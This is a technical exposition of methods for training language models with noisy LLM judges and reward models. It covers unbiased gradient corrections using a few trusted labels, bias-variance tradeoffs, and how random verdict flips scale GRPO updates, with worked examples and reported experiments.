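A trainer with a few trusted labels can use them to correct the policy gradient directly, without refitting the judge. The trainer computes the judge's gradient on many responses, measures how far the trusted gradient differs from it on a few labelled ones, and adds the average difference to the judge's gradient.

### The correction and its proof

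Let f(y) be the judge's score for response y. The policy writes N responses that only the judge scores, and n others that both the judge and a trusted source score. Usually n is much smaller than N. The corrected estimate is

g̃ = (1/N) Σ s(y_j) f(y_j) + (1/n) Σ s(y_i) (r(y_i) − f(y_i)),

where j runs over the judged responses and i over the labelled ones. If both sets are random samples from the current policy, then

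E[g̃] = E[s f] + E[s r] − E[s f] = E[s r] = g.

The judge's scores cancel in expectation, so the estimate is unbiased however wrong the scores are. The trusted labels can be noisy, as long as they are right on average.

In the three-response example, the judge that scores A, B and C at 1, 0 and 2 gives a gradient of −1/3 at θ = 0, but the true gradient is 1/3. The judge is wrong only about C, where the score function is −1 and the true reward is 2 below the judge's score. The labelled responses add (1/3)(−1)(−2) = 2/3 on average, which brings the gradient from −1/3 to the true value of 1/3.

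### From response-dependent baselines to prediction-powered training

Researchers used this formula before there were language-model judges, on control tasks where the true reward is visible after every action and the problem is noise. An ordinary baseline cannot depend on the response. One that does can follow the reward more closely and remove more noise, but subtracting it changes the average gradient, so the trainer has to add the change back:

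g = E[ s(y) (r(y) − φ(y)) ] + ∇E[ φ(y) ].

Here φ(y) is the response-dependent baseline. Since ∇E[φ(y)] = E[s(y) φ(y)], substituting the judge's score for φ gives the correction above. Statisticians call such a baseline a control variate, a quantity that correlates with the target and has an average that is known or easy to estimate.

*Q-Prop* (2016) built its control variate from a linear approximation to a learned critic. The method stays unbiased however poor the critic is, provided the samples come from the current policy (*Interpolated Policy Gradient*, 2017). *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) uses the fact that some actions consist of independent parts, such as the torques on different joints. The baseline for one part can depend on the others without biasing the gradient. The tokens of a response are not independent, because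 each depends on the ones before it.

Several papers on action-dependent baselines reported large gains, but Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) found that some of the gains came from hidden bias. Their paper, *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, splits the gradient's variance into three parts: which state the sample comes from, which action the policy takes there, and what happens afterwards. Making a baseline depend on the action can reduce only the second part. On a simulated humanoid, with the full observed return as the reward, the third part was much larger than the second. Learned action-dependent baselines also left about as much variance as learned baselines that did not depend on the action.

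The released code explained the discrepancy. Q-Prop's code divided the difference between the reward and the baseline by its standard deviation but did not divide the term it added back, which biased the gradient. When Tucker and colleagues scaled both terms alike, Q-Prop did no better than the standard algorithm it was meant to improve, while the biased version beat both on two simulated locomotion tasks. Another team had reported cutting the variance by up to six orders of magnitude, but its value function was poorly fitted, and adding an ordinary baseline reduced the variance by a comparable amount. That team's code also fitted the baseline to the same batch it was about to correct, which biases the gradient too. This biased version did best on the humanoid task but was unstable on the other.

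Both mistakes are easy to make with a judge. If a trainer standardises the labelled differences but not the judge's term, the estimate becomes biased. In the three-response example, halving only the correction gives −1/3 + 1/3 = 0, so the policy stops learning. If the judge was trained on the labelled responses, it may reproduce their labels, which leaves no difference to correct with. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with cross-fitting, which splits the labels into several folds and corrects each fold with a model trained on the others.

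The negative result for robots need not hold for language models. When the trusted reward is for a complete response, no later events add noise to it, so the only noise comes from the annotator. Using the judge's scores on responses to many other prompts also reduces the variance that comes from having trusted labels on only a few prompts.

Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, uses the same correction to estimate an average from many predictions and a few real labels. Suppose a judge passes 70 per cent of 10,000 answers. On 200 labelled answers, it passes 68 per cent and people pass 60 per cent. Subtracting that 8-point difference from 70 per cent gives a corrected pass rate of 62 per cent. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size, and that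 in large samples its variance is lower than that of a correction based on the judge's flip rates.

Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, brought the method to training by gradient descent. Write ḡ for the trusted gradient on the n labelled responses, f̄_n for the judge's gradient on the same responses, and f̄_N for the judge's gradient on the N others. Their estimate is

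ḡ + λ( f̄_N − f̄_n ).

Setting λ = 1 gives the full correction, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. The bracket averages to zero, so every λ fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate. The method adjusts λ after each step to reduce the estimate's squared length. Since all values of λ give the same average gradient, a smaller expected squared length means less variance.

The same method can be applied to a preference loss. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, first fit a flexible preference model to the human labels. When they train a simpler reward model, they subtract the flexible model's predicted loss on the labelled pairs and add its predicted loss on fresh pairs from the policy that wrote the data. This removes some of the noise from which pairs people happened to label. In theory, it doesn't help if the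 simpler model can represent the preferences exactly, because the expected gradient is then zero on every pair at the optimum. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, the resulting responses beat those of the baselines 77 to 81 per cent of the time.

### Labels that are not random or not fresh

The proof requires the labelled responses to have the same distribution as the judged ones. If people in the three-response example check only the responses that the judge scored below 2, they never check C, so the correction is zero and the update still goes the wrong way. Guerdan and colleagues describe a less deliberate kind of selection, in which crowdworkers opt out of rating highly sensitive content.

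If the trainer knows how likely each response was to be labeled, they can correct for uneven sampling by dividing each labeled response's difference r(y) − f(y) by that probability. For example, a trainer who labels half the high-scoring responses and a twentieth of the rest gives them weights of 2 and 20. Weighting can't correct for responses that had no chance of being labeled. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) study platforms that use earlier votes to choose which models to compare. They prove that some random sampling is necessary whenever the judge is imperfect, though a better judge reduces the amount needed.

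Labels on an earlier policy's responses bias the correction in a similar way. For the outdated evaluator with scores 1, 3 and 0 at θ = ln 2, the correction should be 18/49, the gap between its gradient and the true one. Labels from the policy at θ = 0 give 21/49 instead, because that policy produced B more often. Weighting the labeled responses by ρ(y) = π(y)/π_old(y), the same weights used for an old reward model's data, gives exactly 18/49.

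These weights don't have to be perfect. If the trainer uses approximate weights ρ̂(y), the bias of the corrected gradient is

E_old[ (ρ̂(y) − ρ(y)) (r(y) − f(y)) s(y) ].

Each term in the bias multiplies the error in the weight by the error in the judge's score, so the bias vanishes if either error is zero. Estimators with this property are called doubly robust. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) traces them to causal inference, where researchers have used them since the 1990s to estimate treatment effects. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to pairwise preferences. Its estimator adds a preference model's predictions to a reweighted difference between the human verdicts and those predictions, and uses every labelled pair in both orders to reduce variance. Double robustness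 helps when the data came from a policy that the trainer can only estimate, which is common with public preference datasets.

With long responses, the weights can still make the correction useless. In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) simulated 1,000 labelled and 2,000 judged samples and found that nearly all the weights were close to zero after a large shift. In a typical sample, the correction then almost disappears and the judge's bias remains, even though the estimate is unbiased in theory. Xu and colleagues clip extreme weights, which limits the noise but brings back some bias. Xiang and colleagues use an embedding model to give more weight to labelled responses that are close in meaning to the new policy's responses. Their method estimates a policy's average quality, and labelling fresh responses is safer for training.

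### The limit on what a judge can add

An unbiased estimate that uses a judge can have higher variance than one that uses only the labels. For the judge with scores 1, 0 and 2, suppose the trainer has unlimited judged responses and n labels. REINFORCE on the labels alone has a variance of 0.222/n, while the full correction has a variance of 0.889/n, four times as much. Setting λ = 2/7 lowers the variance to 0.095/n, so even a judge whose gradient points the wrong way can reduce variance more than doubling the number of labels would. But subtracting a baseline of 1/2 from the true rewards, with no judge, gives 0.056/n. A fair test of a judge therefore compares it with labels that already have a good baseline.

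The best choice of λ follows from a short calculation. Let σ² be the variance of the trusted gradient from one response, σ_f² the variance of the judge's gradient, and C their covariance on the same response. (With many parameters, each is a sum over the gradient's entries.) If judged responses are unlimited, the estimate's variance is

(σ² − 2λC + λ²σ_f²) / n.

This is lowest at λ = C/σ_f², where it equals S/n, with

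S = σ² − C²/σ_f².

S is the variance left unexplained when the label gradient is regressed on the judge's gradient. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no λ can bring the variance below S/n, however many responses the judge scores. With N judged responses, the minimum is S/n + C²/((N + n)σ_f²).

Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8. Then S = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, and using the judge is equivalent to having 1/0.36, or about 2.8, times as many labels. With 100 labels and unlimited judged responses, the estimate's variance falls from 0.01 to 0.0036. With 10,000 judged responses, it is already 0.0037, so judging more would barely reduce it.

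A correlation of 0.8 between the two gradients takes quite a good judge. Suppose rewards are right-or-wrong, the policy solves each prompt half the time, the baseline is 1/2, and the judge's mistakes are random. When the average gradient is small compared with the noise, the correlation is about one minus twice the judge's error rate, so a correlation of 0.8 requires an error rate of about 10%.

| Judge's accuracy | Correlation of gradients | S, if σ² = 1 | Equivalent increase in labels |
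|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.04 | 25 times |

Frankel and colleagues cite two further limits. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased evaluation method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. Mani and colleagues showed that tuning λ can do worse than using the labels alone if the correlation is too low for the number of labels, because the trainer must estimate λ from the same small sample.

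### Accepting some bias

ABC-Align, short for adaptive bias control, gets below S/n by giving up unbiasedness. It gives the trusted and judged gradients separate weights, a and b:

f̄_n + a( ḡ − f̄_n ) + b( f̄_N − f̄_n ).

If the judge's bias has length B, the estimate's bias has length (1 − a)B. The weight b affects only the variance. Setting a = 1 gives the method of Shoham and colleagues with λ = b, and setting a = 0 and b = 1 uses the judge alone.

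With unlimited judged responses, the best weights are

a = B² / (B² + S/n), b = (1 − a) + a C/σ_f².

Using these weights is equivalent to averaging the best unbiased estimate, with weight a, and the judge's own gradient, with weight 1 − a. The first has variance S/n and the second has squared bias B², so the mean squared error is (1 − a)²B² + a²S/n. When a is chosen to minimize this error, it equals aS/n.

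In the example with n = 100, a squared bias of 0.001 gives a = 0.22 and b = 0.96, and the error falls from 0.0036 to about 0.0008. Most of that improvement comes from relying on the judge, which has an error of 0.0010 on its own.

| Squared bias of judge | Judge alone | Best unbiased estimate | Best a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 | 0.0008 |
| 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0036 | 0.0026 |
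| 0.1 | 0.1000 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |

A trainer has to estimate B from the same labels, which is hard when B is small. One method estimates B² by splitting the labels in half, computing the difference between the trusted and judge gradients on each half, and multiplying the two differences. With 100 labels and a single parameter, this estimate has a standard error of 0.009, nine times the true value of 0.001. Spreading the noise evenly over 100 parameters reduces the standard error to 0.0009, which is still about as large as B².

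For reward models and DPO, ABC-Align therefore adjusts a and b gradually over many steps. It cannot just minimise the estimate's squared length, as Shoham and colleagues do, because changing a also changes the average gradient, and a short estimate may be wrong. So ABC-Align subtracts an estimate of this effect, again computed from split halves. For GRPO, where the best weights change with the policy, it recalculates them from each batch. The weights then depend on the same labels as the gradient, so the error formula is only approximate. The GRPO version also needs trusted scores for whole groups, so 100 labels cover only twelve groups of eight.

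Frankel and colleagues trained the final layer of a 3-billion-parameter reward model on 80,000 preference pairs. When 1 per cent of the pairs had human labels and the simulated judge flipped 20 per cent of the others, accuracy on held-out pairs was 64 per cent with the labels alone, 70 per cent with the unbiased correction and 77 per cent with ABC-Align. They also tried real reward models as judges, with 5 per cent of the pairs labelled:

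| Judge's agreement with people | Labels alone | Labels and judge pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The judge in the last row had a randomly initialised final layer and agreed with people no more often than chance, yet ABC-Align still gained 5 points over the labels alone. Part of its advantage may come from something other than the judge's information, such as smoother updates. Tuning also matters. In a comparison with 10 per cent flips, the best fixed weights reached about 69 per cent with bias allowed and 67 per cent without. The automatically tuned versions reached 68 and 64 per cent, so half of the 4-point gap between them came from the unbiased method's poor tuning.

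One experiment used DPO to train all the parameters of a 3-billion-parameter model, with trusted labels for 5 per cent of the pairs and a 10 per cent flip rate. Preference accuracy was 64 per cent with the trusted labels alone, 67 per cent with pooling, 69 per cent with the unbiased correction and 72 per cent with ABC-Align. Training on trusted labels alone reached only 68 per cent even when 30 per cent of the pairs were labelled. Another experiment used GRPO on school mathematics, with an answer checker supplying the trusted rewards and a reward model scoring the remaining prompts. Models trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1 per cent of test problems with 5 per cent of prompts labelled and 75.2 per cent with 30 per cent labelled, 1.5 to 2 points more than with the unbiased correction.

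### Whether to insist on unbiasedness

The main argument for an unbiased estimate is that averaging over many steps reduces noise but not bias. In the example with n = 100, ABC-Align's error of 0.00078 consists of 0.00061 in squared bias and 0.00017 in variance. If the policy hardly moves during ten steps and each step has 100 fresh labels, the average of ten unbiased estimates has an error of 0.00036, against 0.00063 for ABC-Align with the same weights. The unbiased estimate already has the lower error after six steps. Minimising the error of each step therefore gives the judge too much weight over a whole run. Frankel and colleagues describe a variant whose bias shrinks to zero over time, but it requires storing one more vector as large as the model.

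This argument depends on fresh labels. In the reward-model and DPO experiments, the trainer used one fixed set of labels throughout. Whatever is unrepresentative about those labels pushes every pass in much the same direction, so their noise behaves like a bias. If the trainer will never have more than 100 labels, the relevant comparison is between 0.0036 and 0.0008, and a little bias from the judge is worth accepting. The success of the biased version of Q-Prop also shows that bias can help even when every action has a true reward.

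Whether the policy improves depends on the update's direction, so neither side of this argument settles it. ABC-Align would use labels to correct a judge that always reports half the true reward, even though that judge's gradient already points in the right direction. In the example with n = 100, ABC-Align leaves a bias of length 0.025, which could reverse a true gradient of length 0.02.

### Testing the direction with the same labels

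The trainer can also use the trusted labels to estimate the inner product ⟨ĝ, g⟩, whose sign determines whether a small step on the judge's scores helps. The trainer should not compute both gradients on the same responses, because their sampling errors would be correlated and the estimate would be too high by C/n on average. With C = 0.8 and n = 100, the excess is 0.008. For a judge with a true inner product of −0.005, the estimate would average +0.003, and the judge would pass the sign check.

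Separate halves remove this bias. The trainer computes the judge's gradient on one half of the labelled responses and the trusted gradient on the other, then takes the inner product. For a policy with one parameter and m responses in each half, the estimate's variance is

(ĝ²σ² + g²σ_f²)/m + σ²σ_f²/m².

Suppose both gradients are 0.1, both variances are 1, and there are 100 labels. The inner product is 0.01 and its standard error is 0.028, so the test is almost uninformative. The judge's gradient doesn't need labelled responses, so the trainer can compute it on 10,000 other responses and use all 100 labels for the trusted gradient. This reduces the standard error to 0.010. With about 400 labels, the estimated inner product would be two standard errors above zero.

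With billions of parameters, the trainer can avoid computing a separate gradient for every labelled response. The inner product is the average over labelled responses of

(r(y) − baseline) · ĝᵀs(y),

and two evaluations of log π(y) are enough to approximate ĝᵀs(y), as they were for the fitted term wᵀs(y). So the trainer can take a small trial step on the judge's scores, record how much the log-probability of each labelled response changed, and multiply each change by the response's trusted reward minus a baseline. A positive average means that the step favoured better responses. The standard error is the standard deviation of these products divided by √n. When several responses share a prompt, the trainer should average them first and count prompts instead of responses.

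This version also works for the optimiser's actual update, after clipping and any rescaling of the gradient, provided the update is small and was computed without the labels used to test it. A trainer who uses some labels to correct the gradient therefore needs different labels to test the corrected update.

The test gets weaker as training succeeds, because the number of labels it needs is inversely proportional to the square of the true gradient's component along the judge's direction. If that component falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the number of labels needed rises from 400 to 1,600. The component shrinks near an optimum, where a constant bias is also most likely to reverse the update.

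## Training on right-or-wrong verdicts that contain random mistakes

Testing an update's direction can take hundreds of trusted labels, and the trainer has to repeat the test as the policy changes. Random mistakes in right-or-wrong verdicts are easier to handle because two numbers describe them. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that the evaluator accepts a wrong response, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the probability that it rejects a right one. Mistakes are random if the FPR is the same for every wrong response and the FNR is the same for every right one, regardless of length, wording or any other feature.

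### Random mistakes multiply the gradient by J

Let r(y) be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let v(y) be the evaluator's verdict. A right response gets an average verdict of 1 − FNR and a wrong one an average of FPR, so

E[ v(y) ] = FPR + J r(y), with J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

This J is Youden's index, and has nothing to do with the expected reward J(θ). Putting the verdict into the policy gradient gives

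E[ s(y) v(y) ] = FPR · E[ s(y) ] + J E[ s(y) r(y) ] = J g,

since an offset that every response shares cancels. What remains is the true gradient, multiplied by J.

With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3, right responses pass 70 per cent of the time and wrong ones 20 per cent. J is the difference, 0.5, so the expected update is half as long as it would be with error-free verdicts and points in the same direction. If J is zero, the verdicts carry no information, and if it is negative, the update points in the opposite direction.

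A more accurate evaluator can be less useful for training. On a prompt that the policy solves 5 per cent of the time, an evaluator that rejects every answer is 95 per cent accurate but has a J of zero. The evaluator in the example is about 80 per cent accurate on the same prompt, but a policy can learn from it.

*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that reward noise with a mean of zero leaves the REINFORCE gradient unbiased. The noise from flipped verdicts can't average zero for a given response, because a mistake can only lower the reward of a right response or raise that of a wrong one. Flipped verdicts therefore shrink the gap between the average rewards of right and wrong responses.

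### A larger step does not restore the lost precision

A higher learning rate makes up for a shorter gradient but also amplifies the sampling noise. If the score function is about equally long for right and wrong responses, the number of responses needed for a given relative precision is proportional to the variance of the verdicts divided by J². On a prompt solved half the time, the example evaluator's verdicts have a variance of 0.2475, against 0.25 for perfect ones. The noise is almost unchanged but the signal is half as large, so the trainer needs about four times as many responses as it would with perfect verdicts. On a prompt solved 5 per cent of the time, it needs about 15 times as many.

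*On Training in Imagination* points out that trainers can often pay for less noisy rewards, for instance by averaging several annotators. On the prompt solved half the time, averaging three independent verdicts per response cuts the number of responses needed from four times the clean number to twice, but raises the number of verdicts from four times to six times. The extra verdicts are therefore worthwhile if a response costs more to write than to judge. Calling one judge three times would not help if it repeated its mistakes.

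### Correcting the verdicts

If the trainer knows both flip rates, a change of scale makes the verdicts right on average. The corrected reward is

r̂(y) = (v(y) − FPR) / J.

In the example, an accepted response gets a corrected reward of (1 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.6, and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.2)/0.5 = −0.4. A right response averages 0.7 × 1.6 + 0.3 × (−0.4) = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = 0. El Mansouri and colleagues take this correction from work by Natarajan and colleagues (2013) on classifiers trained with noisy labels.

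GRPO undoes the correction, which only shifts the rewards and multiplies them by a positive constant. Standardising the rewards within each group removes both changes. If a group's verdicts are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the corrected rewards are 1.6, 1.6, −0.4 and −0.4, but the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1 with or without the correction.

The noise still affects GRPO because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the verdicts, σ̃. If σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, the noisy GRPO gradient is J σ/σ̃ times the clean one. Clean GRPO gives a prompt solved 5 per cent of the time 2.3 times the weight of one solved half the time. With the example's flip rates, the relative weight falls to 1.2, because the mistakes increase the variance proportionally more where the true rewards barely vary.

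El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide the centred, corrected rewards by an estimate of σ. They take the variance of the corrected rewards in the group and subtract the part that the flips contribute:

Z = Var(r̂) − [ m · FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − m) · FPR(1 − FPR) ] / J²,

where m is the group's average corrected reward. On a prompt solved half the time, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.99 in large groups. The flips account for 0.74 of it, and the remaining 0.25 is the true variance.

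Z is erratic when groups are small. The experiments used groups of five, and if the example evaluator accepts four of the five responses, Z is −0.08, even though a variance can't be negative. The method replaces negative values with a small positive floor and divides by its square root, which gives that group large advantages.

### Estimating the flip rates

To estimate the rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20 per cent of the training problems, which have known solutions. They spoil half of these solutions by changing numbers or adding bugs, then count how often the reward model accepts spoiled solutions and how often it rejects correct ones. Because reward models give continuous scores, the researchers count a positive score as acceptance.

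| Reward model | Task | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | mathematics | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | mathematics | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | code | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

For mathematics this takes 747 solutions of each kind. The paper's worst-case bound on the error in J is 0.11 at 95 per cent confidence, but the usual standard error is only about 0.02. Sampling error is also fairly harmless because, with one pair of rates for all prompts, a wrong estimate of J rescales the gradient without changing its direction, provided the estimate has the right sign. A more serious worry is that a correct solution with one number changed may be easier or harder to catch than the mistakes a policy actually makes.

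*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an alternative by Cai and colleagues that estimates the false-negative rate during training. A small model rechecks about 10 per cent of the responses that a rule-based checker rejects. Cai and colleagues offer two corrections, one of which needs only this rate. Both act after GRPO's normalisation, so it can't cancel them. With real verifiers, the gains over the rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

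### What the correction gained

El Mansouri and colleagues first flipped the verdicts of an exact answer checker at known rates. They trained with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The table gives percentage accuracy on school mathematics. With clean verdicts, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% and Llama-3.2-1B 65.7%.

| FPR, FNR | J | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
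|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

The correction helped in every comparison. With real reward models and estimated flip rates, it raised Llama's accuracy from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent under AceMath and from 64.0 to 68.5 per cent under the other mathematics reward model. Qwen's accuracy rose by about 2.3 points under each. On code, Qwen gained 1.5 points and Llama gained 0.1.

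It is less clear why the correction helped. With one pair of flip rates and no division by the standard deviation, it only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. The optimiser, AdamW, adapts its steps to the recent size of the gradient, so multiplying the whole gradient by a constant makes almost no difference. The factor matters mainly because it raises the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty. Correcting at J = 0.5 with a penalty weight of 0.01 is nearly the same as leaving the verdicts uncorrected and setting the weight to 0.005. The experiments did not include that simpler run as a control.

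Chance may also play a part, since each figure comes from one seed. At mild noise, Llama's corrected runs beat its clean run by about 5 points, and El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a regulariser. But a comparison with ordinary GRPO shows roughly how far two equivalent runs can differ. Correcting the verdicts while still dividing by their standard deviation should change nothing, for the reason given above. Yet with one reward model, accuracy was 76.5 per cent without the correction and 72.8 per cent with it. Adding the variance estimate Z raised accuracy to 79.1 per cent, but this 2.6-point gain over the uncorrected run is smaller than the 3.7-point gap between the two runs that should have matched.

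### How the share of wrong answers changes over a run

J describes one update. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow the whole run for a policy that either answers a prompt rightly or wrongly. Let q be the probability of a wrong answer, and let a single parameter z control it through the logistic function. The score function is then 1 − q for a wrong answer and −q for a right one. GRPO's normalised advantages differ by J/σ̃, on average, between right and wrong answers, so the expected update to z is proportional to −q(1 − q) J/σ̃. A small change in z changes q by q(1 − q) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

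dq/dt = −η (J/σ̃) q²(1 − q)²,

where η is the learning rate.

Every factor on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines where the run ends. If J is positive, q falls towards zero, however noisy the verdicts are. If J is negative, q rises towards one, and if J is zero, q only drifts. Allowing for several kinds of right and wrong answers multiplies the speed by another positive factor, so the direction stays the same. The policy must be right occasionally at the start, because q stays at 1 if it starts there.

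Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate" and estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. Their equation implies a greater slowdown late in a run. With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3, going from 50 to 90 per cent right takes 2.4 times as long as with clean verdicts, and reaching 99 per cent takes 5 times as long. False negatives cause most of the late slowdown. They keep the verdicts varying even when nearly every answer is right, so GRPO keeps dividing by a sizeable standard deviation.

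To test the prediction, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems for two epochs, with no KL penalty and five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems.

| FPR, FNR | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0, 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7, 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
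| 0.6, 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The effect clearly changes sign at J = 0, but its speed fits less well. Training at J = −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability in the time that training at J = 0.3 took to add a few points. Rad and colleagues suspect that a failing model writes longer responses, which hit the length limit and score zero. That would add false negatives and lower J further.

The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because the equation also depends on σ̃. At 13 per cent accuracy, J/σ̃ is about 1.55 if all the mistakes are false negatives and 0.7 if they are all false positives. When most answers are wrong, false positives add many spurious passes to the groups, while false negatives remove only some of the few real ones. Rad and colleagues instead cite their result on late convergence, but that result favours false positives, so it can't explain the gap. A judge's false positives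 therefore do more harm than its false negatives when the policy is usually wrong, and less when it is usually right.

### Flipping whole groups or single responses

Two evaluators with the same flip rates can produce different training results if their mistakes follow different patterns. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with groups of 16 responses and no KL penalty. The reward was the share of unit tests passed. In their main experiment, a flip inverted every test result for all the responses in a group.

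| Flip rate | J | Average reward late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

The loss at 20 per cent is less than a point, though the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Inverting every verdict in a group flips the sign of its advantages and leaves their standard deviation unchanged, so GRPO's average update shrinks to exactly J times its original size.

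Flipping the verdicts on individual responses at a rate of 10 per cent did more damage than flipping whole groups at the same rate. The final reward was 0.863 against 0.883, and the gap was larger for GLM4 9B, at 0.835 against 0.895. Most of these settings had only one or two seeds. Group flips probably do less harm because they leave unanimous groups unanimous. If all 16 responses are right, flipping the group marks them all wrong, so their rewards stay equal and there is no update. Flipping single responses at 10 per cent gives such a group at least one false verdict 81 per cent of the time, and dividing by the standard deviation turns the resulting difference in reward into a full-sized update. Such groups become more common as the policy improves.

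Plesner and colleagues also tested a grid of unequal flip rates, with one run for each combination. Each figure is the best validation reward from a single run.

| FPR (rows), FNR (columns) | 5% | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.896 |
| 15% | 0.906 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.901 | 0.860 |
| 30% | 0.905 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.895 | 0.888 |
| 40% | 0.887 | 0.896 | 0.875 | 0.851 | 0.843 |
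| 50% | 0.878 | 0.886 | 0.864 | 0.823 | 0.781 |

Every cell with J of at least 0.4 lies between 0.869 and 0.906. These results can't show whether false positives are worse than false negatives. For each group, the design randomly decides whether to mark every passed test as failed and, separately, whether to mark every failed test as passed. If it makes only one of these changes, all responses get the same reward and the group drops out of the update. If it makes both, the advantages reverse, and if it makes neither, they are intact. Swapping the two error rates leaves the probabilities of these three outcomes unchanged, so mirror-image cells are repeat runs of one condition. The difference between the corners, 0.896 with mostly false negatives and 0.878 with mostly false positives, is therefore noise between runs. Mirror-image cells differ by up to 2.6 points, which gives a measure of that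 noise.

The bottom right cell has a J of zero, yet its reward is far above the untrained model's 0.487. The noise did not affect the 0.25 penalty for failing to produce a code block, so even this policy could learn to format its answers.

Real judges' mistakes differed from random flips at a moderate rate. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best reward of 0.871, compared with 0.704 for a 4-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge's scores rose while the true reward fell, which random mistakes with a positive J should not cause.

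### Slower learning or a worse policy

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J only delays the same result, while El Mansouri and colleagues prove that it leads to a strictly worse one. Both are right about the training they analyse, and their conclusions differ because of the KL penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) writes clean GRPO with a KL penalty as a sequence of policies, each depending on the previous success rate and the reference policy. El Mansouri and colleagues add flip rates to this sequence and show that it settles at a lower success rate. The effect is easier to calculate in the version that does not divide by the standard deviation. There, the best policy under a penalty of weight λ multiplies the reference policy's odds of a right response by exp(J/λ), where J is the difference in average score between right and wrong responses.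 If the reference policy is right 20 per cent of the time and λ is 0.2, clean verdicts lead to 97 per cent and verdicts with J = 0.5 lead to 75 per cent. Further training does not close that gap, but lowering λ to 0.1 does. Rad and colleagues find the same kind of limit when they add a penalty to their own equation.

This effect is tiny when the penalty is light. El Mansouri and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.01, at which the formula predicts 99.98 per cent even for J = 0.1. Their uncorrected runs lost up to 31 points, so most of the loss must come from something other than the resting point.

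One possible explanation is the length of training, since they stopped every run after ten epochs. Under the equation for q, a run with flip rates of 0.2 and 0.3 reaches about 94 per cent by the time the clean run reaches 99. A comparison at that point would show a loss of 5 points, although both runs are heading for 100. The code experiments have the same limitation, and Rad and colleagues say that two epochs are too few to show where their runs would have ended.

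El Mansouri and colleagues left clipping out of their main runs, so a batch of mistaken verdicts could move the policy further than usual. In a separate 50-step test without the correction, restoring ordinary clipping raised Llama's accuracy by about 6 points at each of three noise levels, roughly as much as the correction had raised it without clipping. Using the correction with ordinary clipping added another 2 to 8 points. With very tight clipping, the correction raised accuracy by about a point at the two lower noise levels and lowered it by a point at the highest.

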